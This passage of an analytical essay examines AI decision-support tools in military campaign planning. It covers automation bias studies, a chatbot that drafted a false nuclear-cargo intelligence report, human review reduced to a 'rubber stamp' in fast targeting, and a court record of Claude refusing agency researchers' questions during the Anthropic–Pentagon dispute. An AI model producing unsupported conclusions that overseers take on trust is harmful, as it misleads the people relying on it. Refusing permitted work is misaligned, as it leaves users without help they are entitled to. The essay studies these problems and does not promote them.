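These designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary designs that displayed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Tired planners at the end of a shift most need this help, but they are less inclined to think hard, so the designs may work least well for them.

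Later studies have been less favourable to having people make their own judgement before seeing the AI's. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine X-rays of animals with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the tool's output agreed with it less often afterwards, whether the tool was right or wrong. When they disagreed with the tool, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion, and they rated the tool as less useful. Recording an answer first did not slow them down, but it seems to have made them more stubborn without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

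Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with 70 doctors and a language model in *From Tool to Teammate*. Doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored about 85 percent, and those who formed their own first scored about 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, who scored about 75 percent.

A calculation with invented figures shows why the results can go either way. Suppose planners choosing between two bridges pick the right one 80 percent of the time on their own. The software recommends the right bridge in 90 cases out of 100, and its errors are independent of theirs. A planner who always follows it is right 90 times. Another planner decides first, then accepts half of the software's good corrections and rejects three quarters of its bad ones. In the 90 cases where the software is right,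 this planner starts with 72 correct choices and 18 wrong ones, and fixes 9 of the wrong ones. In the other 10 cases, the planner starts with 8 correct choices and keeps 6. The total is 72 + 9 + 6 = 87 correct choices, 3 fewer than the planner who always follows the software.

If the software is right 70 percent of the time, always following it gives 70 correct choices out of 100, while deciding first gives 56 + 7 + 18 = 81. With these figures, the two approaches break even when the software is right about 86 percent of the time. During a campaign, a headquarters will commonly be unable to measure how often its software is right, so it will not know which approach to prefer. The calculation also counts every error equally, even though a wasted detour delays the brigade by three hours and a weak bridge delays it by ten.

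A prompting assistant needs a draft plan before it can ask about one, so its users have usually made their own judgment first. This should make them less likely to follow its prompts blindly but, if they behave like the radiologists, more likely to dismiss them. A designer could try to reduce these dismissals by having the assistant prompt early, while the staff is still writing down assumptions and before anyone has argued for the northern bridge in front of the commander.

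### Ignoring good advice

People can also err by ignoring a correct prompt. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use its forecasts, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. People seem to forgive a colleague's mistakes more readily than a machine's.

Experts may be especially prone to discounting advice from an algorithm. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that members of the public often gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. People who worked in US national security and made forecasts regularly gave the algorithm's advice less weight than the public did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. The West Point findings are therefore a little less reassuring, since a group can appear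 resistant to bad advice partly because it resists advice in general. A test of appropriate reliance has to count both overruling the system when it is right and following it when it is wrong.

People can also fail to benefit from a language model that outperforms them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors a set of difficult cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and doctors without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Some of the doctors may have rejected good advice, but others probably never asked for it. A prompt that appears automatically would remove the need to ask.

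Luke Cropsey, the Air Force general who wants people to be able to second-guess AI, described how people stop doing so. At the Air & Space Forces Association's panel in February 2026, he recalled the first navigation apps on phones. Drivers who thought they knew better took their own route and got stuck behind an accident that the app had accounted for. After ten or fifteen such experiences, they began to follow the app. He said the apps now show alternative routes and how much longer each would take because drivers need to trust them. Unlike planners, these drivers found out within the hour whether the app had been right.

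Shannon Pallone's Space Force programme had to remove its automation because the battle managers, who direct operations as they unfold, could not defend its answers to a superior who might ask, "Are you sure the machine is right?" Pallone said the automation could go back in once they had enough practice to list the factors behind an answer and the points at which the machine stops. She spoke in general terms, without giving a date or naming the system, so it is unclear whether her programme has done this. She also said that removing automation was much simpler than adding it to a system built without it.

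The battle managers were arguably right to reject answers they could not explain, but as a result nobody used whatever good advice the system contained. A prompt makes a decision much easier to explain to a superior. If a general asks why the brigade changed its route, the planner can open the engineers' report and point to the figure of 50 tonnes, without knowing how the software found it.

Colonel Tim Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter programmes, described on the same panel how pilots learned to work with uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside them. At first the pilots wanted their tablets to show them everything the aircraft were doing. After many simulated flights, they asked to see less and less. This is partly a success, because the pilots had seen the software behave as promised and could stop supervising every move. But the students with the flight simulator came to miss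 changes on their gauges by relaxing their supervision in the same way.

### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes a case in which people deferred to AI on a matter of war and peace. According to an intelligence report that circulated through the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered that the report was false, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which relays CNN's account, based on four anonymous sources.

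An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts from government databases and concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, the analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went out to military officials. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Which kind of chatbot it was may not matter much, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's tools are mostly copies of commercial ones with cosmetic changes, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat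 cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*.

The government has not given its own account. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence on the manifest originated, responded to CNN's questions, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, who seems to have accepted the chatbot's conclusion without checking it against the manifest, although the public accounts do not say what the analyst checked. It fits the officers who launched the aircraft less well. They may not have known that AI was involved, since the report looked like the ordinary ones they were used to trusting. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force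 intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on.

Accounts differ on who caught the error. Townhall (2026) credits an analyst at Special Operations Command with reviewing the underlying work. The other accounts say that this analyst wrote the false report, and that officials found the mistake when they took a closer look shortly before the operation. The second version is more likely, because several outlets that summarise CNN in detail agree on it, and a post by a CNN reporter, which Townhall quotes, also credits "officials".

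Nobody has explained publicly why the officials looked again. A final review of the intelligence may be routine before armed troops board a foreign ship, in which case a planned check worked, or someone may have found the claim surprising. None of the accounts mentions a routine review, and TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that there is no information on which checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation. Officials also told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces. Even if the review was planned, it came after the aircraft had taken off, which is very late for a question that anybody with the manifest could have asked on the first day.

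A prompting assistant could have asked the analyst that question before the report went out: "The report says the cargo is nuclear-related. Which line of the manifest supports this?" The software would have to trace every claim in a report back to a source and show that a chatbot had drawn the conclusion. The prompt should also go to a second person with access to the manifest, because an analyst who had used AI to reach the conclusion and write the report could easily use it to answer the prompt as well.

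## The argument for leaving the decision to the commander

People overlook reports, follow bad advice and dismiss good advice, so it is fair to ask why a person should make the final choice at all. Officers tend to treat the answer as obvious. Spelled out, their argument has four premises:

1. Someone must answer for a military decision, and a machine cannot.
2. The law of armed conflict requires judgments that people have to make.
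3. Campaign decisions depend on aims and values, which data do not settle.
4. A person who decides can catch errors that the system cannot.

If all four premises are true, the commander should decide and software should help. But someone could accept all four and still want the software to recommend a bridge, because a commander who receives a recommendation can still answer for the choice, apply the law, weigh the aims and look for errors. The argument for limiting software to flags and prompts also needs the premise that recommendations weaken people's own judgment. The experiments on deference give that premise some support.

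### Answering for the decision

Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues use as their model, lists five elements of command. A commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and uses them to make decisions and to lead. Software could take over some of the decision-making, but it cannot be accountable. If a corps loses forty tanks at a weak bridge, an inquiry can question the commander and the army can dismiss them, but neither makes sense for a program. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that if an autonomous weapon did something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, it could be unfair to blame the programmer or commander, because neither could have predicted it, and pointless to blame the machine.

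However, commanders constantly answer for decisions they did not make. Under mission command, the approach that NATO and many Western armies profess, a commander states the intent and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry out that intent. Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to have a similar relationship with capable machines. They argue that the popular standard of "meaningful human control" assumes a person micromanaging a simple machine, and they propose "meaningful human command" instead. Generals could then answer for the software's choice of bridge as they would for a colonel's.

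A colonel who does the reasoning behind a general's order shares responsibility for it. The colonel has a career and a conscience at stake, and can tell the general that the order makes no sense. If software replaces the colonel, the general alone answers for reasoning that nobody on the staff did. In *Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies* (Hurley, 2026), James Hurley, an Air Force major and F-15 pilot, concludes that AI increases the burden on the human operator and warns of moral injury, the distress that people suffer after events that violate their deepest beliefs.

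This reply shows that delegating to software has a drawback, but not that it is always wrong. A general who understands the software and confines it to a narrow task can fairly answer for what it does. Answering for a campaign plan is much harder, because nobody can list in advance everything the plan might get wrong. Leaving the decision to people does not guarantee accountability either. People approved the strike on the school in Minab, and in October the Pentagon still had not published its investigation.

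### Judgments under the law

Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, take precautions to limit harm to civilians, and refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The duties therefore apply to headquarters planners as well as pilots. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* also treats the rules on attacks as obligations of persons, not of weapons.

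Suppose that bombing a bridge behind enemy lines would probably kill six civilians and delay an enemy brigade by a day. Software can estimate both figures, but it cannot work out from them whether six deaths are excessive for a day's delay, because deaths and delay have no common unit.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they do not act out of fear or anger. Software with a fixed threshold would also apply the same standard to the thousandth target as to the first, which a tired legal adviser may not. But somebody has to choose the threshold, and that person makes the proportionality judgment for attacks they have not seen. A bridge might carry the only road to a hospital, or an enemy brigade might already be surrendering. The law leaves plenty of room for calculation, but it is hard to see how anyone could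 meet its requirements without a person judging the particular attack.

The legal premise applies to attacks, which are only part of a campaign staff's work. The law restricts other decisions much less, such as which bridge one's own brigade should use or how much fuel to send to a port, so the case for leaving these to a commander has to rest mostly on the other premises.

### What the campaign is for

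The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay make the best-known version of the argument from values in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as where the enemy will be tomorrow, and judgment means working out how much each possible outcome matters. Machine learning makes prediction easier, and they argue that this makes good data and human judgment more valuable, because predictions are of little use to someone who does not know what they want.

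In the river example, suppose the software predicts that the northern route will get the brigade across three hours sooner but with 24 more casualties. The commander should choose it only if saving an hour is worth more than eight casualties. That depends on facts that even perfect predictions about the two routes would not include, such as whether an encircled division can hold out until morning or whether the government expects a ceasefire at midnight.

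Writing down a commander's values works well for routine choices. Staffs can weight the criteria they use to compare courses of action, and software could apply those weights or infer them from past decisions. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to succeed where the data are good and the judgment is clear, as in much administrative work. The weights are less stable for a campaign, because people often discover what they care about only when they see the options, and a government may change its aims during a war. Past campaigns are also a poor source for inferring the weights, because they are few and their commanders were pursuing other aims.

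Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before chatbots could draft a campaign plan. A modern language model can write fluently about what an hour is worth, and may raise considerations the commander has forgotten. This makes it more useful as an adviser, but does not give it the authority to decide how many casualties a government will accept. Even the commander has that authority only within limits set by political leaders.

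### Catching the system's errors

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had no better sensor than the satellites, but he correctly judged the warning to be false, partly because he expected a war to begin with far more missiles.

In a more ordinary example from Hurley, an airborne mission commander notices the situation has changed, decides the risk is no longer acceptable, and calls off part of the mission. Hurley borrows the term "graceful extensibility" from David Woods, a professor at Ohio State University, for the ability to stretch beyond one's plans when something surprising happens. People can also draw on facts that never reach the database, such as what an ally says in a phone call.

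People miss many of a machine's errors, and someone who sometimes overrules software that is usually right can make more wrong choices than someone who always follows it. Even so, leaving the decision to the commander is well worth it if one correction prevents a disaster and each wrong intervention causes only an hour's delay.

People may also be better at noticing absurd output, as Petrov did, than at improving output that is slightly wrong. Still, this premise will weaken as the software improves. It is also a better argument for having a person check the decision than for having the commander make it. An experienced analyst with time to read the reports might catch more errors than a busy general.

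### The case for delegating more

The opposing argument is that if software made fewer fatal mistakes than a staff, insisting on a human decision would mean accepting extra deaths, and the soldiers who died would have little reason to care that a person had made the decision.

Staffs are also tired during a campaign. Dawson and Reid, in *Fatigue, Alcohol and Performance Impairment* (1997), found that after 17 hours awake, people performed about as badly on a hand-eye coordination task as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 percent. Planning a river crossing is a different kind of task, but nobody would want a general to plan one while similarly impaired. Software works as well at 04:00 as at noon, and it already does some staff tasks much faster than people.

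In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026), Elise Annett, a research fellow at the US National Defense University, argues that operations on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace now interact faster than unaided people can follow. She would therefore vary the human role with the tempo and the risk. A person might approve each action, supervise a machine that acts on its own initiative, or shape the machine's aims and thresholds beforehand. Her essay presents no trial, but it describes a real problem for any rule that gives the person the same role every time.

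Sparrow and Adam Henschke go further in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023). They expect AI to direct human fighters, an arrangement closer to a minotaur than to the centaur military writers often imagine, in which a human head directs a machine body. Software is improving at analysis faster than robots are improving at moving through a ruined city, so an army that used people and machines for what each does best would have AI plan and soldiers fight. If soldiers under AI direction survived more often, commanders would have a moral reason to allow it. The forecast concerns ground combat, but it could apply even more easily to a headquarters, where most of the work is analysis.

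The argument from speed is weaker for campaigns than it first appears. If a staff takes 6 hours to choose a crossing and the brigade needs another 48 hours to assemble, refuel and move, an instant decision would shorten the operation from 54 hours to 48, or by 11 percent. Faster planning would help more with the 72-hour cycle for air sorties, much of which is planning. The argument from lives is harder to answer. If software made better campaign decisions by the commander's own standards, the commander would need a strong reason to overrule it. The premises about accountability and values would still apply, but they would have to justify the loss of more lives. Nobody has shown that software is this good at running campaigns, and there are few chances to test it during a war.

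#### What rivals say they delegate

Ross Coffman, a retired general and former deputy head of US Army Futures Command, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI. He offered no evidence in the article, and his example, a weapon that detects movement and fires automatically, does not involve a headquarters.

China's *Position Paper on Regulating Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) calls for weapon systems to stay under human control. The commitment may be narrower than it sounds. China publicly supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in 2018, but on criteria that Hepworth and colleagues consider technologically and logically implausible. Russia favours such weapons more openly. In a 2019 paper for the United Nations talks in Geneva, it argued that they could make fewer errors than human operators, and it has insisted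 that each state should choose its own form of human control.

So neither government declares the aim that Coffman attributes to it. But these are diplomatic papers about weapons, and governments write such papers partly to influence other governments. They are poor evidence of what the two armies do, and they do not settle who decides on a campaign plan.

A country can feel pressure to delegate decisions to AI just because it believes its rival will. The United States is itself preparing to use more autonomous systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October 2026, and two months later an internal memo set deadlines for establishing it, as Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). A Chinese planner who took this as evidence that America aims to replace humans would be reasoning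 about as well as Coffman.

### Why the operational level

A missile flying at twice the speed of sound covers about 680 metres a second. If a ship detects it 20 kilometres away, the crew has about 29 seconds before it hits. Navies therefore have defensive guns and missiles that can fire automatically while a person watches and can stop them.

It is consistent to let a machine fire within seconds but forbid it to choose a bridge in a campaign plan, because a person has already made most of the decision to fire. The captain chooses when to switch the system on and what it may shoot at, and its targets are usually objects flying towards the ship. Nobody can restrict a campaign plan so tightly, and an error in one can put thousands of people in the wrong place. Commanders at the operational level also have hours to decide, so the delay from waiting for a human does less harm.

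Hurley draws a similar boundary for the uncrewed aircraft that will fly alongside American fighters. He wants operational planners to keep authority over any decision with effects beyond the immediate fight, such as departing from a planned strike time or accepting more risk. A late strike by one aircraft can leave another formation exposed, a danger that the pilot may not know about and the software may not account for.

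The boundary is less clear for targeting. A headquarters may prepare a list of a thousand targets over several days and then strike them within hours. The list belongs to the operational level, but by the time someone checks an individual target, they may be working almost as fast as an air-defence crew. For the principle to help with such a list, the prompts have to arrive while the staff is still compiling it.

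### What the rules require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), does not require a person to approve each shot, although Americans often assume that policy already requires a person to decide. The directive requires that the weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Arms Control Association points out that it does not define this phrase. In 2021 an Army colonel responsible for defences against drones claimed that the directive did require a person to approve each shot, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* replied that he was "simply wrong".

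Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some supervised weapons, including those that defend a base or a crewed ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. That exemption covers the ship in the example above, provided the weapon targets objects and not people.

The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems, which seems to exclude a campaign planning assistant. The boundary is not entirely clear, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapons that point out possible targets to an operator or rank the ones selected. Maven does similar work on a map and can also pass on strike orders, so a lawyer might argue that it is part of a weapon system. An assistant that asks about a bridge's load limit is almost certainly not part of one.

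The main American rules for such an assistant are the law of armed conflict and the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020. Personnel must use appropriate judgment, remain responsible, and understand the technology well enough for their role. Each system needs a well-defined use, and the Pentagon must test it for that use. These requirements are sensible, but they do not limit software to prompting the commander, so a system that recommends one plan to a commander who approves it could meet all of them.

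Newer policy favours more delegation. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 aims for an "AI-first" force and treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, which guides how headquarters choose what to strike. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the new text describes a future move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That can be true alongside the new text, because the official described present practice and the doctrine's chapter concerns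 the future.

The weapons directive may change too. A presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days from early June to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. That disagreement will make it hard to write clear rules.

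The International Committee of the Red Cross comes closer to the principle. In 2021 it urged states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Its broader position on AI is that these systems should serve human decision-makers and not replace them, particularly in decisions that affect people's lives. The committee cannot make law, but governments pay attention to its reading of the Geneva Conventions.

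In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted one resolution on lethal autonomous weapons and another on AI in the military domain. The second matters more for a headquarters because it extends the discussion beyond weapons and affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. Neither resolution is binding. Hepworth and colleagues report that the expert group in the separate Geneva talks on autonomous weapons has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase is more flexible, so states can more easily agree to it without changing what they do.

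### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also try to limit how armed forces use AI. Anthropic, whose Claude models ran on the Pentagon's classified networks, refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive argued that today's models are too unreliable for such weapons, and that the weapons cannot be relied on to exercise the judgment that trained troops do. He did not object to decision support, and listed operational planning among Claude's existing uses.

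The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use". Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to the German broadcaster DW. The department objected to a supplier setting the limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Pentagon's position, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that commanders face operational uncertainty if the supplier of a critical tool reserves control over lawful uses. The worry is reasonable for a headquarters, since an assistant that stops working mid-operation could be worse than none. Amodei replied that, to the company's knowledge, the two exceptions had not held back the forces' use of its models.

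In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company sued. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against one designation. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the court described the government's record as "slim" and found that the designation unlawfully punished Anthropic for speaking out.

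On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a potential operation would breach its terms. The majority found it reasonable to fear that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths. It also held that the law does not require hostile intent, though the dissenting judge thought it does. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which criticizes the ruling, notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

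The two sides still describe the limits differently. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that Anthropic's terms also rule out "battlefield management applications". Such a restriction would cover much of command and control and go well beyond the two exceptions in Amodei's statement. Michael added that the Pentagon no longer uses Claude for war activities.

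Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Unless the court rehears the case and reverses the ruling, the Pentagon can continue to exclude Claude from its supply chain.

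## When an assistant decides in effect

Critics of military AI mostly accept that a person gives the final approval, but they object that software can still settle the outcome by controlling which data and options appear and how long anyone has to respond. Annett and Giordano (2026) describe in *Losing the Loop* how this could happen gradually. At first the software only gathers data and makes suggestions, and the officer's own judgment is active and visible. Later the software also filters and ranks the data while operations speed up, until the officer mostly supervises. By then, they argue, the "ranking, framing, and narrowing" of information has partly determined the decision.

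E-International Relations (2022) published a simpler version of the argument, that a decision is the output of a process rather than a single moment, so software used anywhere in the process will shape it. This is also true of maps and staff officers, so the objection has force only if the software replaces the person's judgment rather than just informing it.

A prompting assistant is open to the objection even though it never recommends anything, because choosing what to ask about is its whole job.

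### Selection, framing and tempo

Selection means choosing what the person sees. Suppose that at 16:30, half an hour after the engineers' report on the northern bridge, a scout reports that enemy artillery can now reach the road to the southern one. The assistant asks the planner about the engineers' report but not about the scout's, and the planner sends the brigade south into shellfire. The assistant in effect settled the route by picking one report, because the planner would probably have chosen differently after reading both. This is true even though the assistant never mentioned the southern bridge and the planner was free to choose any route.

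An assistant that compares reports with the plan's assumptions is prone to this mistake. The plan uses the northern bridge, so it assumes nothing about the southern road, and the scout's report doesn't contradict it. The assistant will therefore find more faults in the staff's chosen plan than in the alternatives. A designer can reduce the problem by having the assistant run the same check on the new plan before the staff sends the order.

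Selection matters more when everyone uses the same system. Defense One quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. This could help, since unconnected databases were part of the problem at Minab. But if Maven leaves out a report, staff have fewer other systems where they might find it.

Framing means choosing which options to present and how to describe them. After the prompt about the engineers' report, the software might offer two buttons, one to keep the northern crossing and one to switch to the southern. A planner in a hurry will probably press one of them and not think of sending only the tanks south. Wording matters too. If the brigade has to relieve an encircled division by 08:00 and the southern route would get it there at 07:00, the software could describe that route as three hours slower than the northern one or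 as an hour ahead of the deadline.

Armies already fix some options in advance. US doctrine uses "decision points", moments when the staff expects the commander to make a key choice, and staffs usually list the possible choices beforehand. During an operation, reports come in so quickly that it is hard to tell whether a decision point is near, so staffs may be tempted to give this work to software. The software would then determine when the commander faces the choice, even if officers had written every option.

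Tempo is the pace at which decisions reach a person. Suppose the software drafts 40 movement orders at 16:00 and sends them at 18:00 unless someone cancels them. A lone planner has the authority to cancel any of them, but checking each one takes six minutes, so the planner can check only 20 in two hours and the other 20 go out unread. An assistant that only prompts the planner for a decision can still do so too late for the planner to prepare another route.

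### 2,000 targets in 96 hours

The most widely quoted figures on tempo come from a lawsuit about air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued Elon Musk's company xAI over gas turbines that power its data centres. In June 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because the armed forces use xAI's Grok model. Its filing, *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), quotes a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. He said AI enabled American forces to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the war with Iran.

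Task & Purpose confirmed that the declaration is authentic. Stanley made it in support of a motion that depended on AI being important, so he had a reason to give AI full credit. The government's memorandum attributes the result to Grok working through Maven, but *Pentagon reveals Musk’s Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026) quotes the sentence with its original subject, Maven's "frontier workflows". The figures therefore describe what a whole targeting system achieved, not what one model did.

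The forces struck 2,000 targets in 96 hours, an average of one every 2.9 minutes. Officers may have had longer than that to review each target, because staffs can prepare targets long before a war and several people can review different targets at once. Eleven reviewers on duty around the clock could have spent 30 minutes on each target within the 96 hours, but three would have had less than nine minutes for each. The quoted parts of the declaration do not give the number of reviewers or when they started.

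The average also understates the pace in the busiest period. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026) relays a count of nearly 2,000 in the first 48 hours, which would mean the pace hardly dropped on the second day.

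Nobody can seriously weigh a target in 86 seconds, so any careful judgment behind the first day's strikes must have come earlier or from many people working in parallel. In March more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the strike on Minab. According to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*, they asked whether AI output was subject to human review "and at what point". The timing matters because a review two days before a strike and a click two minutes before it both count as human review.

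### The dispute over Lavender

An intelligence officer who used Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. The same officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". This account appears in an extract published by Longreads (2024) from the journalist Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, which was based on the testimony of six intelligence officers. According to Utrecht University, the investigation's main claim is that the software marked as many as 37,000 people as potential targets.

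At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. The check would catch very few errors, since an officer who confirms that a target is male learns almost nothing about whether he is a fighter.

The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. In a reply to the Guardian, it described Lavender as "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. In a later statement, the IDF called the claim that Lavender selects targets autonomously "completely false". Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' accounts because Abraham's article names none of them.

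The two sides contradict each other about what the software did, but they may not disagree about the 20 seconds, because the IDF described what its directives require and the officer described what happened in practice. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), which compares the two accounts, quotes the scholars Renic and Schwarz as saying that the purpose of such systems, as the reports describe them, is "target expansion, not refinement". If they are right, the software also affects tempo, since each added name leaves less time to review the others unless reviewers are added too.

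The later Israeli statement says that the tools focus the analyst on information likely to be relevant, which is also what a flag does. Even if the denial is entirely accurate, it does not explain how the tools judged relevance or what the analysts missed as a result.

### What an approval button proves

*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), the notice for a hearing held in the US House of Representatives on 16 September, names decision support systems among the technologies that are changing how armed forces behave. Anna Mysyshyn, director of the Institute for Innovative Governance and one of the five witnesses, testified that an approval button does not demonstrate human control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

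Mysyshyn's point seems right. A button shows that somebody could have said no, but finding out whether that person exercised judgment requires knowing what they saw, what else they could have looked up and how long they had. The coalition quoted by JURIST goes further, claiming that keeping a human in the loop cannot prevent the lethal consequences of faster targeting and risks becoming "rubber-stamping". This is too sweeping, since officials stopped the operation against the Chinese ship after looking more closely at the intelligence.

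Hegseth stated the Pentagon's position to the Senate Armed Services Committee in the spring: "We follow the law and humans make decisions." *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) points out that commanders are legally responsible for lethal decisions, but the law sets no explicit limit on where AI may be used in the process leading up to those decisions. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that the current approach is to "sprint as fast as we can with scissors".

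Hegseth could be right about who gives the order, and Mysyshyn could still be right to ask what that proves. To answer her, the Pentagon would need to show what information its officers had when they approved a target.

### A test of who decided

One way to find out who decided is to ask whether the outcome would have changed if the person had disagreed, or if the system had shown different data.

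If a person's disagreement would have made no difference, the software decided. This test covers the 20 movement orders that went out unread, because the planner might have objected to several of them but had no chance to. It does not cover a planner who approves everything without reading it. That planner could have stopped the brigade by refusing, but never considered the matter enough to disagree.

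The question about other data is meant to identify such cases, but taken literally it includes far too many. A prompt about a cracked bridge is supposed to change the commander's choice of route, but this standard would imply that the engineers who reported the crack made that choice.

A fairer test is whether the planner would stand by the decision after seeing the reports that the system left out, reading the same facts in different words, or taking another hour to think. If the planner would still prefer the southern road after reading the scout's report, the planner made the decision; otherwise, the system's selection of reports determined it.

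This version of the test gives sensible answers for the real cases. At Minab, a reviewer could presumably have had the school taken off the list by objecting, and any reviewer who knew it was a school would surely have objected. So the missing data settled the outcome, but they were missing because of an old record and an unconnected database, not because an AI system had chosen to leave them out. The test can show that people did not really decide, but finding out what determined the outcome takes further investigation.

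Whether Lavender or its users decided on targets depends on whose account is true. The software in effect decided nearly every case if officers checked only whether a target was male, but analysts decided if they examined each target independently, as the IDF says its directives require. An inquiry could settle this only with a record of what each analyst had on screen, which a headquarters has to start keeping before anything goes wrong.

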